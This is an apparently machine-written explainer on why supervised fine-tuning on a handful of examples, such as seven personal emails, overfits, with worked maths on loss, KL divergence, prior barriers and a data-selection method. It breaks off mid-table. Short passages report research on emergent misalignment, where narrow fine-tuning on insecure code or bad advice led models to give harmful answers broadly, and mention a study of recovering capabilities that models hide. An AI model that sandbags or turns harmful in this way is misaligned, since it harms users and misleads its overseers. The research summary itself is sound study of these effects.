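# Fine-tuning language models on a few examples: why supervised training struggles and what the alternatives are

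## What fine-tuning on a few examples means

Fine-tuning means further training a machine-learning model that has already learned something general, so that it does one particular thing better. The most common form for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person supplies prompts with the answers they want, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. The method is routine with thousands of examples, but most people have only a handful, so the results are often disappointing.

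A person might have seven of their own emails and want a model to write an eighth that sounds like them, with their greeting, their usual length and their way of turning down an invitation. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studies almost exactly this problem. Its experiments cover twenty writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, with seven pieces by each used for training and other pieces by the same writer kept for testing. Each of the seven has to become a demonstration, meaning a prompt paired with an answer that the person wrote or approved. For an email, the answer is the email itself, and the prompt is a request that would have produced it, such as an instruction to ask an advisor for feedback.

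### What the model is before the emails arrive

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps, so for a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ (reading the bar as "given"):

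$$P_\theta(abc)=P_\theta(a)\times P_\theta(b\mid a)\times P_\theta(c\mid ab)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These probabilities also determine the model's style. If "I hope this message finds you well" is very likely after a greeting, the model's emails will usually open that way. Shaikh and colleagues found that phrase typical of GPT-4's emails.

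Training sets a chat model's probabilities in stages. Pretraining fits the weights to a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with other office-holders and scraps of website data. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages, answers in two sentences.

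Instruction tuning comes next. It is large-scale SFT on questions and good answers, in a fixed format whose special markers separate the user's turn from the model's. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Later recipes have added further stages, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

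Lambert describes the RLHF stage as largely about style. So the person with seven emails starts from a model that already has a style, shaped by tens of thousands of other people's judgements.

### The loss, worked through

SFT adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

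$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the answer's tokens before position $t$. The sum runs over the answer only. Trainers normally mask the prompt, so the model learns to write replies and gets no practice at writing requests.

Suppose the prompt asks for a line confirming a meeting, the person's answer was "See you Friday", and each word is one token. If the model gives "See" a probability of 0.25, then "you" 0.8, then "Friday" 0.5, the three terms are 1.386, 0.223 and 0.693, and the loss is 2.303. This equals −log 0.1, because the whole answer has probability 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.380. It reaches zero only when the model gives every word a probability of 1.

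The formula doesn't distinguish "See you", which is a habit of the writer, from "Friday", which happened to fit that week. Predicting either one better lowers the loss in the same way.

The same point comes out of a quantity that recurs throughout this subject, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{z}P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

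Suppose a person signs off with "Cheers" 90% of the time and "Best regards" 10% of the time, while the model uses them 20% and 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the person's habits to the model's is 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 1.36 nats, so the direction matters.

If demonstrations come from a distribution $q$, the average SFT loss equals the entropy of $q$, which training cannot change, plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,P_\theta)$. SFT therefore moves the model towards $q$. With unlimited emails, $q$ would be the distribution of emails the person writes, but with only seven, it is in effect the distribution that puts probability 1/7 on each one. The model approaches that distribution if training runs long enough.

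RLHF uses the divergence differently, as a restraint. In its usual form it maximises the expected value of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed copy from before, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ a weight. Averaged over the model's own answers, the second term is $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, a charge for drifting away from the copy.

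Researchers call a model a policy when they think of it as something that acts. Training is on-policy when it uses text that the current model has just generated, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else. The seven emails are off-policy because a person wrote them. During SFT, the model predicts the fiftieth word of an email from the person's first forty-nine, but in use it has to predict that word from its own first forty-nine, which may already contain mistakes. In the theory of imitation learning, a learner that errs at rate $\epsilon$ on its teacher's examples can accumulate a loss that grows as $\epsilon L^2$ over a sequence of length $L$, but corrections on the learner's own attempts can reduce this to $\epsilon L$. Lambert treats the result as an analogy for language models, because the proof concerns discrete right-or-wrong actions and language models output probability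 distributions.

### Changing the weights, or only the prompt

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. Most people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes as the standard approach for large models. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction beside it:

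$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times d$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$. The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with $d=4096$ and $r=16$, which leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Since $W$ never changes, removing the correction gives back the original model.

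Studies disagree on whether LoRA reduces quality compared with full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects earlier comparisons in which LoRA did worse. On T5-base, a small model, it trailed by an average of 1.96 points across more than 100 tasks. On Llama-2-7B it trailed at ranks 16 and 64, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. But Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* relays a 2025 result from Thinking Machines Lab that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. The choice seems to matter little in the seven-email case. Shaikh and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on a few of the writers they studied, saw no significant difference, and used LoRA for everything else.

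LoRA does not make up for having little data. Seven emails of 200 tokens each total 1,400 tokens, while a single adapted matrix in the example above has 131,000 trainable numbers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* warns that a larger adapter needs a larger training set.

The person could also leave the weights unchanged and paste all seven emails into the prompt above the new request, which is called few-shot prompting. The emails then take up space in every request, and OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists shorter prompts and lower token costs among the reasons to fine-tune.

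### Deciding whether the eighth email is any good

An email has no single correct version to score against, so researchers mostly use win rates. They show a judge two outputs from different methods and count how often it picks each method's output. In Shaikh and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 received a real text by the author and two generated texts, and chose the generated text closer to the real one. The team ran every comparison in both orders because model judges can favour whichever text comes first.

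Model judges also tend to prefer text written by models, especially their own. Shaikh and colleagues noticed this in the Turbo versions of GPT-4, so they chose an older version. They checked their results with 16 people, many of them PhD students, who each gave four demonstrations and later chose between emails in 20 blind comparisons.

A method's win rate depends on which other methods it is compared with. When every method meets every other equally often, the win rates always average 50%, so adding a weak method raises the rates of the others. The samples can also be small. In the 16-person study, SFT won 55.5% of its comparisons and GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt won 51.6%. Each method took part in 128 comparisons, so the difference is five wins.

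### How few is "few"

Papers and product guides use "few" for quantities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The smallest sets have fewer than ten demonstrations, such as the seven emails or the four demonstrations that each participant in the user study provided.

Commercial fine-tuning services require or recommend more examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10, so the person with seven emails could not submit a job. It reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones, then rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more if those have no effect. OpenAI is closing the service, however. It shut out organisations that had never used it on 7 May 2026, and its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Google Cloud, which still offers tuning for its Gemini models, recommends at least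 100 to 500 examples for best results. Its companion guide, *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models*, suggests starting with 100, growing to thousands if necessary, and putting quality far ahead of quantity. Neither company's guide gives the experiments behind its figures, so they are best read as working advice.

"A few examples" can also mean about a thousand. Shaikh and colleagues say that ordinary supervised or preference tuning can require roughly that many, citing LIMA among others. LIMA is a paper by Zhou and colleagues on tuning with a small, carefully chosen dataset. A thousand examples is few compared with Tülu 3's million, but it is too many for one person to write by hand, and a method that works with a thousand may be useless with seven.

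### Ability, manner and facts

The number of examples needed also depends on what the model has to learn from them. If the model can already do the task, a few examples can be enough to show which task is wanted. Any capable model can already sort reviews into positive and negative, for instance. Lambert calls the general idea that post-training draws out abilities already in the base model the elicitation view. Lambert doubts that this view describes the heavy reinforcement learning behind current frontier models, but thinks it probably holds for the lighter training used to specialise a model.

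With the seven emails, by contrast, the model can already write an email, and the person wants it to stop writing the kind it normally would. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example, a user who wants emails in their own style, to distinguish drawing out an ability from steering a model to a new pattern of output. The paper tests base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families with examples in the prompt. On tasks that required steering, such as predicting one individual's survey answers, the instruction-tuned versions were significantly less accurate than the base versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, they were more accurate in 8 of 24 and less accurate in 2. The models had no extra training on the examples, so the result does not carry over directly to fine-tuning, but it suggests that a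 model that is better at drawing on its abilities is not necessarily better at being steered.

Shaikh and colleagues used SFT to train the base version of Mistral 7B, which has no chat style to unlearn, on the demonstrations. The resulting model won about one comparison in ten against their own method, which started from the instruction-tuned version. They suspect that a handful of demonstrations cannot teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

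Learning new facts differs from learning a style. A sign-off that appears in seven emails will probably suit the eighth, but one client's new address doesn't help a model predict the next client's, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of facts. In the email experiments, judges picked the text that sounded more like the author. An email in the right voice could win even with the wrong date, so the results don't measure how well a model learns facts. Someone who needs the eighth email to have the right date would do better to put the date in the prompt.

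## How supervised fine-tuning overfits a handful of examples

Suppose the person with seven emails opens 80% of everything they write with "Hey". The chance that all seven training emails open that way is 0.8 multiplied by itself seven times, or 21%, and in that case the model gets no example of any other greeting. SFT is a form of maximum likelihood fitting, meaning that it looks for the weights under which the examples are most probable. If $k$ of $n$ emails open with "Hey" and the model gives that opening probability $p$, the greetings add

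$$-k\log p-(n-k)\log(1-p)$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $p=k/n$, which for seven out of seven is $p=1$. A fully fitted model therefore gives other greetings no chance at all, although the author uses one in every fifth email.

The sample can miss rarer habits entirely. A habit found in 10% of the author's emails, such as a joke in the postscript, is missing from all seven 48% of the time. The author would need 29 emails for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Incidental features can also look like habits. If a hundred such features, like a mention of a late train, each appear in 5% of the author's emails, on average about four of them will appear in two or more of the seven. Two out of seven is 29%, nearly six times the true rate.

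The greeting is an easy case because all seven emails have one, so the model sees seven examples of the same choice. Later in an email, hardly any two examples share the same preceding words. Only one training email begins "Hey Tom, sorry for the slow reply about", so the loss is lowest when the model gives the next word in that email a probability of 1. Most positions in an email are like this.

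In practice, training starts from the chat model's probabilities and stops after a chosen number of epochs (passes through the examples), before the loss reaches its minimum. Suppose the chat model initially gives "Hey" a probability of 0.3, and all seven training emails open with it. The table treats all other greetings as one alternative.

| Probability the model gives "Hey" | Loss per greeting, training emails | Expected loss per greeting, author's future emails |
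|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.38 |

The training loss falls throughout training, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. The loss on future emails falls by half, then rises above its starting value. The usual safeguard is to keep some examples out of training and stop when the loss on those starts to rise. Someone with seven emails can hardly spare any, and the check would be weak even if they did. If they held out two emails, both would open with "Hey" 64% of the time, and the overfitted model would then pass the check.

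### Training length and luck

Experiments on small sets show the same rise and fall. *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* (2024) trained a model on 50 samples, a small set for this literature, for between 1 and 16 epochs and found pronounced overfitting under SFT. With 800 samples, SFT came close to its best accuracy after five epochs, and accuracy then dropped sharply. SFT was the baseline that the paper's own method had to beat, so it may not have been set up as well as it could have been.

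Two runs on the same few examples can also produce models of different quality. Researchers saw this in 2020 with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that most people fine-tuned to classify text. Runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights, could reach clearly different accuracy. Some runs that looked like failures recovered when trained for more steps.

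Part of that trouble came from BERT's design. Fine-tuning it meant adding an output layer with random starting weights, whereas a chat model writes its answer as text and needs no new layer. LoRA normally starts with the matrix $B$ at zero, so every run begins from the same model. But results still vary between runs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which is about recovering abilities that models hide, repeated full fine-tuning five times each on 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations and found that the results varied less with more demonstrations. The choice of examples also adds chance variation, as the greeting arithmetic shows, and Shaikh and colleagues' SFT results differ a good deal from one author to the next.

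### Memorised content

"Overfitting" covers several faults, which don't all have the same remedy. The model may reproduce memorised content, such as details of a meeting from a training email, in an unrelated email. It may lose diversity, so that its answers to one prompt are more alike than the author's own would be. Its errors may compound once its text no longer resembles anything in the demonstrations. It may also forget abilities it had before fine-tuning. A model can have one of these faults without the others. For example, it could write varied, original emails but be worse at arithmetic than before.

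The standard test for memorisation prompts the model with the start of a training text and checks whether it continues word for word when it always picks the most probable next token. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, ran this test after every epoch on models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights. They trained on at most 5,000 samples for up to eight epochs, prompted with 12 to 20 tokens and looked for an exact match on the next 20. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the models did best on held-out text or on the task itself. A model saved at its best validation score may therefore already recite training text.

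Slack and Al Moubayed also found that a model's output shares many runs of four to six tokens with a training passage before the model can recite the whole passage. Stopping training once the average overlap score reached 20 out of 100 reduced memorisation with little loss of performance. Computing the score requires only the training examples, so it would suit someone who has no emails to hold back, but the threshold comes from sets hundreds of times larger than a set of seven.

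Email seems especially prone to memorisation. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained several models for a single epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 50, leaving out anything the original model could already recite. Pythia-1.4B memorised 0.015% of sequences from ordinary web text and 4.6% from the Enron corpus of company emails. Borkar and colleagues attribute the high rates for email and chat largely to duplicated and templated text.

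The percentages come from training on a million sequences, so they do not carry over to a handful of examples, but the effect of duplication might. Ten epochs on seven emails showed the model each email ten times, which is much like training once on a set with ten copies of each. Memorisation also grew as a power of model size across models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The exponent was between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the data, so doubling the size raised memorisation by roughly 30% to 80%.

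Before training a model, Borkar and colleagues could also predict which sequences it would memorise. Their classifier used measurements from the original model, such as how much one training step lowers the loss on a sequence. In most settings it ranked a memorised sequence above an unmemorised one at least 90% of the time. So which sequences a model memorises depends a good deal on how easily it could already fit them.

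### Lost diversity

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how similar a model's answers to the same prompt become after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion weights each on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and had each model write several responses to every test prompt. They scored similarity with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the responses share more words and phrases.

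For Mistral-12B, the score rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on short stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short prompts. On short prompts, all six models started between 8 and 32 and ended between 36 and 47. On stories, the score roughly doubled or more for five of the six, but fell slightly for Qwen-3-8B, from 24.9 to 22.3. Qwen-3-8B had already been instruction-tuned and kept attempting step-by-step reasoning even without a chat format.

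The answers also got better, with a model judge scoring Mistral-12B's stories 3.9 out of 5 before SFT and 4.8 after. Fine-tuning is meant to narrow output somewhat, since a base model can continue a prompt in any direction, including ones nobody wants. The person with seven emails wants only as much variety as their own writing has, which is less than a chat model offers. Self-BLEU doesn't compare output with the author's writing, so it can show that output narrowed but not that it narrowed too far.

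Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of diversity to SFT neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and eroding the variety that the model learned in pretraining. Changing the loss to address either cause recovered some of the diversity, which supports their explanation. With seven examples, the neglect of rare patterns should be much worse, because about half of the habits that each appear in 10% of emails will be missing from the data. This is an extrapolation, since all of their training sets were large, and a short run on seven emails might erode the pretrained variety less than a long run on 52,000 examples.

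### Errors that compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) traces the $\epsilon L^2$ bound for imitation learning to what happens after the learner's first mistake. The learner is then in a situation the teacher avoided, and it has no example of what to do there.

They show that the bound is tight, citing an earlier example by Kääriäinen. In that example the expected number of mistakes over a sequence is

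$$\frac{L}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{L+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, this comes to 9.4 mistakes. If the learner always saw the correct history, as it does in training, the figure would be 0.5. The formula applies to sequences in which one mistake makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels it. Errors compound less in most writing, because one clumsy phrase doesn't spoil the rest of the email.

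In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the learner acts, the teacher says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the corrections join the training set before the next round. DAgger aims for a learner that makes few mistakes on its own attempts. If a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost once the teacher takes over, a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on those attempts does worse than the teacher by at most $u\epsilon L$. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. With the seven emails, the person would have to keep correcting the model's drafts, which takes more of their time with every round.

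The quadratic bound counts wrong choices. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss that SFT uses. That loss scores the whole text at once, and their proof works at that level too. It assumes that the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, that one policy covers every step, and that some policy in the class of candidates $\Pi$ matches the teacher exactly. The shortfall is then at most of the order of

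$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $R$ the range of the total reward. The older bound has an extra factor for length.

For someone with seven emails, length may be less of a danger than it seemed, but the bound is still divided by the number of demonstrations, and seven is small. An email writer also breaks the assumption about the teacher, since they may answer the same request differently on different days. For teachers who vary like this, Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the reward grows with length, unless mistakes are recoverable. In their own tests on language generation, performance was mostly independent of length, with some complications. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) similarly finds that compounding errors look milder when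 actions are discrete, as tokens are, and that changing the learning method cannot always prevent them in continuous control, as with robots.

Agents that use a browser are an intermediate case. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the quadratic argument to them. The argument fits them better than it fits email, because one wrong click can open a page that no demonstration covered.

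Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, looked for the effect in Qwen3-4B, a current language model. They trained it on reasoning written by a larger model, then compared its next-token predictions after its own text with those after the larger model's text. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions grew as the text got longer, which they interpreted as accumulating error. But two different texts lead to different predictions anyway, and the divergence also grew for the larger model. Better evidence is that models improved by about 3% on average when trained on their own attempts, with the larger model's corrections inserted where the attempts went wrong.

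*DistillLens* (2026) uses a cleaner measure. It adds up how far a student model diverges from its teacher along the student's own text, subtracts the error expected without drift, and reports the excess as a percentage. The calculation needs the teacher's probability for every next word. Those probabilities don't exist when the teacher is a person who wrote seven emails, so we can only guess at the size of the effect there.

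### Forgetting

Forgetting is easy to overlook because the person testing the email model tests it on emails. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking, bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, unrelated to the training, through each fine-tuned model and the original model, and averaged the difference in activations (the internal numbers a model computes for each token) over the first five tokens.

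That difference reflected the subject of the training. Amplifying it while a model wrote made the model bring the training topic into its answers to unrelated requests. For example, a model trained to like cats put a "cozy cat coffee" into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent that could see the differences identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them, even with ten times as many questions.

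Minder and colleagues then removed the bias by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along that one direction with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data went up. On ordinary web text, loss went down for two of the three models, so the bias had made those two worse at ordinary text, while Gemma 3 1B showed no clear change. Minder and colleagues interpret the bias as overfitting, because every training text shared a subject and a model could lower its loss by always leaning towards it.

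The false-fact sets held 40,000 documents each. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With two web texts for every document the traces were almost gone, although Llama 3.2 1B then learned the false facts less well. Using fewer training documents also weakened both the traces and the learning. This suggests that a model trained lightly on a handful of emails would forget little but also learn little, while one trained hard enough to pick up the style might still lean towards it everywhere.

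A model can also lose safety behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. One training set used the highest-voted answer to each question, and the other used the lowest-voted. Even the highest-voted answers led to harmful answers on unrelated questions, though the lowest-voted did more damage. Abilities can also weaken when the demonstrations leave them out. For example, a reasoning model trained on answers alone can begin to reason less.

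### Seven examples fit many rules

Suppose all seven emails were informal and went to colleagues. They fit the rule "write informally", but they fit "write informally to colleagues and formally to customers" and "write informally about work" equally well. If two rules give the seven emails the same probability, they have the same loss, and no amount of training on those emails can separate them. How the model writes an eighth email, to a customer, depends on the model before fine-tuning and on how training changes it.

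*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned chat models to write code with security holes. The models, most clearly GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, also began giving toxic and harmful answers to general questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. The educational examples also contained insecure code, but their context changed which rule best fitted them, from something like "harm the user" to something like "help with a lesson".

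Training on insecure code could in principle have taught the models only to write insecure code. Zhang and colleagues report Soligo and colleagues' (2026) finding that this narrow solution is less stable and harder for training to reach than the broad one, in which the model behaves badly in general. They tried to avoid the broad solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule clearly reduced the spread of bad behaviour while fitting the training data equally well.

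They also asked how much of the outcome was settled before fine-tuning began. They recorded the original model's activations on hundreds of test questions and used them to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer to each question would be. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness, leaving a large share to the training data and chance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that a question's distance from the training material, measured in the model's activations, also strongly predicted how bad the answer would be.

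*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on artificial tasks, each with a good and a bad way of doing it, and varied the share of the bad version in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. It then trained each model for only eight steps on the bad version of one task in one subject area. The pretraining mix made little difference to how far the bad behaviour spread when the task was easy, but for the hardest task the spread seemed to depend on exposure to the bad version in pretraining.

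None of this work used a handful of examples. Betley and colleagues trained on thousands, and the eight-step runs used synthetic tasks. The findings may still apply to seven emails, because even thousands of examples didn't determine which rule the model would learn, and seven would constrain it even less. A style is also milder than malice, so the same mechanism would produce less alarming results, such as a model that answers a customer's complaint with "Hey" and a joke.

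The wording of the training prompts gives some control over how far a trained behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) argues that the spread depends on how the character brought out by the training context compares with the model's default assistant character. It also cites earlier studies in which describing a trait in the training prompts made the trait less likely to appear elsewhere. By that reasoning, an author's style should leak less if the prompts ask for an email in that author's style than if they only ask for an email.

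The opposite problem is that the model never learns the style, because its existing tendencies favour a different one. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) gives a way to measure how strongly the model favours the competing style over the intended one when training starts.

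## The prior that a few examples have to outweigh

A chat model can usually write a casual email when asked, but by default it gives its stock style a much higher probability. Fine-tuning starts from that preference, so the author's emails have to provide enough evidence to outweigh it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how many emails that takes.

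Imagine that only two styles exist, the stock style and the author's. The odds on the author's style after the emails are the odds before, multiplied by how much more probable that style makes each email. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{author}\mid\text{emails})}{P(\text{stock}\mid\text{emails})}=-B+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_{\text{author}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{P_{\text{stock}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

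Here $B$ is the prior barrier, the logarithm of how many times more support the stock style had at the start. If every email adds the same evidence $K$, the right-hand side is $-B+nK$.

Suppose the barrier is 10 nats, so the stock style is about 22,000 times as probable as the author's before training. Suppose also that each email adds 4 nats of evidence for the author's style, meaning the email is about 55 times as probable under that style as under the stock style.

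| Emails | Log odds on the author's style | Probability of the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | +2 | 88% |
| 4 | +6 | 99.8% |

Each email adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability barely changes at first and then jumps. Someone who tried two emails and saw little change might give up one email too early.

The average evidence per email is the KL divergence from the author's style to the stock style. The sign-off from earlier ("Cheers" in 90% of the author's emails and 20% of the model's) contributes 1.15 nats per email, and the greeting ("Hey" in 80% and 30%) contributes another 0.53. If these were the only differences between the styles, six emails would on average just cancel a barrier of 10 nats. The evidence varies a lot between emails, and when the author ends one with "Best regards", that sign-off counts 2.08 nats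 against the author's own style.

The seven informal emails to colleagues from the previous section fit several rules equally well, so the prior alone determines how the model writes to a customer.

Language models seem to behave roughly like this when the examples are in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that the probability of the behaviour in the examples follows the same S-shaped curve, although later examples count for less than early ones. The evidence from $N$ examples grows in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which fits a similar curve to models working out the structure of a graph, gives the number of examples at which the balance tips:

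$$N^*=\left(\frac{B}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. With $B=10$ and $\gamma=4$, this is 2.5 examples if later examples count fully and 6.25 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. Both papers concern examples in a prompt, where the weights stay fixed, so fine-tuning may not follow the same curve.

### A bound for many possible styles

A real model has far more than two styles to choose from. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* therefore works with a whole space of possible behaviours, which it calls concepts. Each concept $\theta$ is a way of answering prompts, and $\pi(\theta)$ is the support that pretraining gives it. The barrier compares the wanted concept $\theta^*$ with its best-supported competitor:

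$$B(r)=\sup_{\|\theta-\theta^*\|\ge r}\log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

Concepts closer than $r$ to the wanted one count as close enough. If $B$ is zero or negative, no competitor has a higher prior than the wanted concept. The evidence per example, $K$, is the average evidence against the competitor that is hardest to distinguish from the wanted concept. That competitor may not be the one with the highest prior, so the analysis combines the worst prior with the worst evidence.

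After $n$ examples, the probability left on all competitors together is at most

$$\frac{1}{m}\exp\left(B-\frac{nK}{8}\right)$$

where $m$ measures how much prior support lies very close to the wanted concept. To leave at most a share $\delta$ on the competitors, it is enough to have

$$n\ge\frac{8}{K}\left(B+\log\frac{1}{m\delta}\right)$$

With $B=10$, $K=4$, $m=0.1$ and $\delta=5\%$, the bound is 31 examples, or 11 with no barrier. Both are far more than the three emails of the two-style case, mainly because the proof counts only an eighth of each example's average evidence, to allow for unlucky samples and for concepts that nearly match. By this bound, 31 examples would be enough in this case, but 20 might be too.

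A separate condition also applies, and for small sets it is the more demanding one. The theorem holds only when $n$ is at least

$$\frac{8M^2}{K^2}\log\frac{N}{\eta}$$

where $M$ is the most that one example can count for or against a competitor, $N$ is the number of small regions needed to cover all the competitors, and $\eta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. $M$ cannot be smaller than $K$, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. If $\eta$ is 5%, the threshold is therefore at least 24 examples whatever the barrier, which already rules out the figure of 11. If a single email can count for 12 nats when the average is 4, the threshold is at least 216. For seven emails, the theorem could offer only a guarantee with at least a 42% chance of failing.

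### Why gradient descent is different

The bound describes an ideal learner. Its final distribution over concepts, $q$, is the one that makes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\right]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

as small as possible. The first term rewards fitting the examples, and the second charges for moving away from the prior, much as RLHF charges a model for drifting from its reference copy.

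Ordinary SFT has only the first term. If trained to convergence, it would fit the seven emails whatever the model had favoured before. In practice the prior still has an effect because training starts from the chat model's weights and stops early. The size of that effect depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, neither of which appears in the formula.

Repeated epochs are a bit like counting the same email several times. In the two-style case, counting one email three times would bring the author's style to 88%, the same as three separate emails would, but without any new information. This would explain how a long run on a few emails can outweigh a strong prior. But incidental details, such as a mention of a late train, are also counted several times. So the person with seven emails has to choose between a short run that leaves the stock style in place and a long one that memorises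 the emails.

### Choosing examples by their barrier

*Overcoming Prior Barriers* also uses the theory to choose training examples. The method, called PASS, is meant for someone who has a large pool of examples but can train on only a small part of it.

PASS starts from a reference set of questions with correct answers and groups the answers into clusters, which stand for the concepts. The true barrier can't be measured directly, so PASS estimates it by having the untrained model answer the reference questions and checking whether the internal representation of each answer lies closer to the correct answers or to wrong ones. Clusters where the model's answers tend to lie closer to wrong ones get more of the training budget. PASS then adds examples one at a time, favouring those that resemble the correct answers in the neglected clusters and avoiding near-duplicates.

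The training sets contained 5,000 or 10,000 examples chosen from a pool of 300,932, and training used LoRA for three epochs. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness and multilingual question answering.

| Model and examples chosen | No fine-tuning | Random choice | Best other selection method | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
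| Mistral-7B, 5,000 | 26.9 | 49.3 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B, 10,000 | 26.9 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
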